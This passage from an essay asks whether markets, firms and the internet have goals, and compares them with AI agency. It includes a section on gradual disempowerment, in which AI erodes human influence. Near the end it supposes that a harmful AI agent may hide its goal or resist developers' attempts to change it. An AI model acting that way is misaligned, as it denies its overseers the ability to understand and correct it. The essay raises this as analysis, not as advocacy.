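His broader claim is harder to accept. If a system can't have goals because it only follows simple rules, then people may not have goals either. A neuron fires or doesn't fire depending on the signals it receives. No neuron wants food, yet people, whose brains are made of neurons, do. One reader asked under his post whether human brains do anything fundamentally different from computation and, if so, by what mechanism. The argument fails unless brains have some extra ingredient, and Fortnow doesn't name one.

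He also says that an AI's apparently goal-oriented behaviour is a property of its training, not evidence of independent agency. But our own goals come from evolution, upbringing and advertising. A goal's origin matters for assigning blame or changing the goal, but much less for predicting whether a system will look for a way around an obstacle.

Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, argued in 2026 that computation is a description that somebody gives of a physical process, so running the right program can't by itself produce experience. If he is right, the first premise of the market argument needs qualifying, because a market "computes" only in the sense that economists can describe it that way. But his argument doesn't affect agency in the technical sense, which doesn't depend on experience.

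In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, the essayist Venkatesh Rao argues that this slide in meaning happens in steps. People begin with a vague human trait such as intelligence and pick out something measurable, such as how many moves ahead a program can look. They extrapolate the measurement, conclude that intelligence has grown with it, and assume that intention and self-awareness have grown too. Finally, they treat the result as a being and ask what it will do to us. Rao points out that by this measure a printed bus timetable, which sets out a thousand moves in advance, would be more intelligent than anyone who can't memorise it.

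Rao's account explains well why people imagine that markets have desires. It answers worries about AI less well, because he thinks those worries make sense only if there is something it is like to be the AI. He grants for the sake of argument that a computer could have experiences at about the level of a salamander, but doubts that GPT-3 has any, since text from the internet isn't a coherent world for it to live in. GPT-3 is now an old model. More importantly, a reader asked him about machines that make plans, change them when they fail and get things done. Such a machine could cause trouble even if it experienced nothing.

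Drexler's preference for the adjective over the noun "a superintelligence" matters here too. He thinks there are many more kinds of intelligent system than kinds of mind. We can say that a market allocates tin at a superhuman level without wondering what it hopes for, but if we call the market a superintelligence, that question seems to need an answer.

### The same farmers, organised twice

Whether a system has aims depends on how its parts work together, not just on whether they exchange signals. A brain and a liver both consist of billions of cells that exchange signals, but only the brain has aims. The comparison with the brain is therefore weaker evidence that a market has aims than it may seem.

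Suppose twelve farmers pump water from the same underground source. Rain adds 100 units a year, and each farmer takes 10, so together they take 120 and the water level falls.

If the farmers simply sell their crops and pay for their own pumping, each may use a little less water as the level falls, because pumping from deeper costs more. But any farmer who saves water mostly leaves it for the other eleven. So the source may run dry even though all twelve know exactly what is happening and none of them wants it.

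Now suppose the same farmers form a cooperative. They agree on a minimum water level, check the actual level every month and cut everybody's quota when it falls below the minimum. With a quota of 8 units each, they use 96 a year and the level starts to recover. If a dry year reduces the refill to 90, they cut the quota again.

The farmers have the same brains and the same facts in both cases. If anything, the cooperative does less computing, since it replaces thousands of separate calculations with one number and one rule. But the cooperative has a goal and changes what it does to reach it. Measuring how much information a system processes would not reveal this difference.

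A market balances supply and demand without having that balance as a goal, though a supporter of the global brain might disagree. If tin is too cheap, buyers run short and offer more until the shortage ends. Sellers raise their prices because they want money, and the balance is a by-product. The market settles into it like a marble in a bowl, whereas a thermostat has a target. Nobody in the market acts to restore the balance when something other than price prevents it.

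### A firm, a market and the internet

Firms, markets and the internet do very differently on List's conditions for group agency.

| | Settles what it believes | Settles what it wants | Acts as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | Yes, through accounts and reports | Yes, through its board and budget | Yes, through staff and contracts |
| Market | No | No | No |
| Internet | No | No | No |

A firm qualifies as an agent, though imperfectly. Its board can adopt a sales forecast that several directors doubt, and its staff will order materials based on it. Its goals can also differ from those of everyone involved. A firm that raises its share price by polluting a river may harm a shareholder who lives downstream, and one that ruins a competitor may harm a shareholder who owns shares in both. Its weakness as an agent is execution, because managers may protect their own jobs even when this harms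 the firm.

Legal status as a firm isn't enough to make something an agent. A shell company can own property, sign contracts and sue people, but if it consists of a letterbox and a bank account, any agency belongs to the people who use it. A government department or a trade union can count as an agent for the same reasons as an ordinary firm. Danzig adds that the lower levels of a bureaucracy mostly follow rules, while the people at the top can think about causes and consequences, so an organisation's agency may depend heavily on a few offices.

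A market meets none of the criteria for agency. The tin price reflects what buyers and sellers believe, but the market doesn't use the price for anything. Buyers and sellers do, and sellers want it to rise while buyers want it to fall. *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023) compares the growth of the market system to a slime mould, whose separate cells merge into one body. The comparison captures how small local markets joined into a vast one. But some slime moulds can crawl towards light after their cells have merged, whereas the world's buyers and sellers have never acted together towards a common goal.

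A market is easy to confuse with the organisation that runs it. American stock exchanges usually suspend trading for 15 minutes if a leading share index falls by 7% in a day. Traders would otherwise keep selling, but an exchange can stop them because it is a firm with rules about what counts as a crash and how to respond.

Prediction markets are a harder case, because their prices look like beliefs. If a contract that pays $1 when a bridge opens on time sells for 30 cents, the price can be read as a belief that there is a 30% chance of that happening. That still isn't agency, because the price doesn't lead to any action. But the economist Robin Hanson has proposed that organisations should adopt whichever policy a market predicts will best serve a goal they have chosen. A city that committed itself to this rule would choose the goal and carry out the policy, while the market supplied the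 forecast. Together they could be an agent, just as a predictor in a loop can be.

The internet has even less unity than a market. It stores both an encyclopaedia's article on the shape of the Earth and the Flat Earth Society's website, and nothing requires them to be consistent. Each network picks its routes by its own rules, which concern delivering messages and not their content, even though routers look purposeful when they send messages around a broken cable.

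Some parts of the internet come closer to agency. Wikipedia's editors share the aim of writing an encyclopaedia and have procedures for deciding what an article will say, including when they disagree. A botnet, a collection of hijacked computers under one criminal's control, can attack a bank as a unit, though the goal is the criminal's. Heylighen's global brain would need a similar way to settle on a goal for the network as a whole. Faster connections and better links between pages wouldn't provide one.

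### Harm that nobody steers

A market can be dangerous without having aims. Farrell and colleagues give the example of carbon emissions. The price of petrol leaves out most of the damage from burning it, and people keep buying and selling it. They also describe how central banks reduced the economy to a few key variables before 2008 and paid little attention to the housing market, where a financial crisis that nobody intended was developing.

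In a 2025 paper, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that AI could lead to a much larger harm of this kind, which they call gradual disempowerment, even if no AI system seeks power. Economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people. Firms needed workers and customers, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers. If AI becomes cheaper and better at these roles, each firm has a reason to replace its staff, and each government has a reason to favour the industries that now provide its revenue. Each decision may make sense to the person who makes it, even as ordinary people lose influence over the economy, government and culture.

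Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages and 20% from taxes on companies. AI then reduces wages by nine-tenths, and the government raises company taxes to make up the difference. Workers now provide 8% of the revenue. A general strike that would once have bankrupted the state would now be only a nuisance, even though no politician set out to weaken the workers.

*Ascended Economy?* (2016) takes the idea to its extreme. It describes an economy that runs itself like a strategy game, in which players mine resources to build weapons, use the weapons to conquer territory, and mine more resources there, forever. The essay acknowledges that this probably goes too far.

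Gradual disempowerment depends on some large assumptions. AI would have to replace people in nearly every role, because people could have considerable bargaining power if even a few roles still needed them. People might also keep their influence by owning shares or by voting. And governments are agents, so they could steer the process even if nobody is steering it now. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the systems affect each other. Companies that no longer depend on workers could use their wealth to influence politics, which would make it harder for voters to regain influence.

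The comparison with markets is most useful for understanding this risk, and in some ways it works better without the claim that markets have desires. After the United States banned alcohol in 1920, people kept selling it, and each time the police closed one bar, another opened. No bootlegger was trying to protect the alcohol market, and many would have been delighted to see every rival go out of business, yet an observer might have thought that the market was trying to survive.

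The difference affects how people can respond to harm. If an AI agent is causing harm, its developers can look for its goal and try to change it, but they have to consider that the agent may hide the goal or resist. A market has no goal to find, and it won't resist a carbon tax, although some of the firms in it will. People have to change the market's incentives instead. The farmers could do this without forming a cooperative by charging for each unit of water, as long as somebody had the authority to set the price and collect it.
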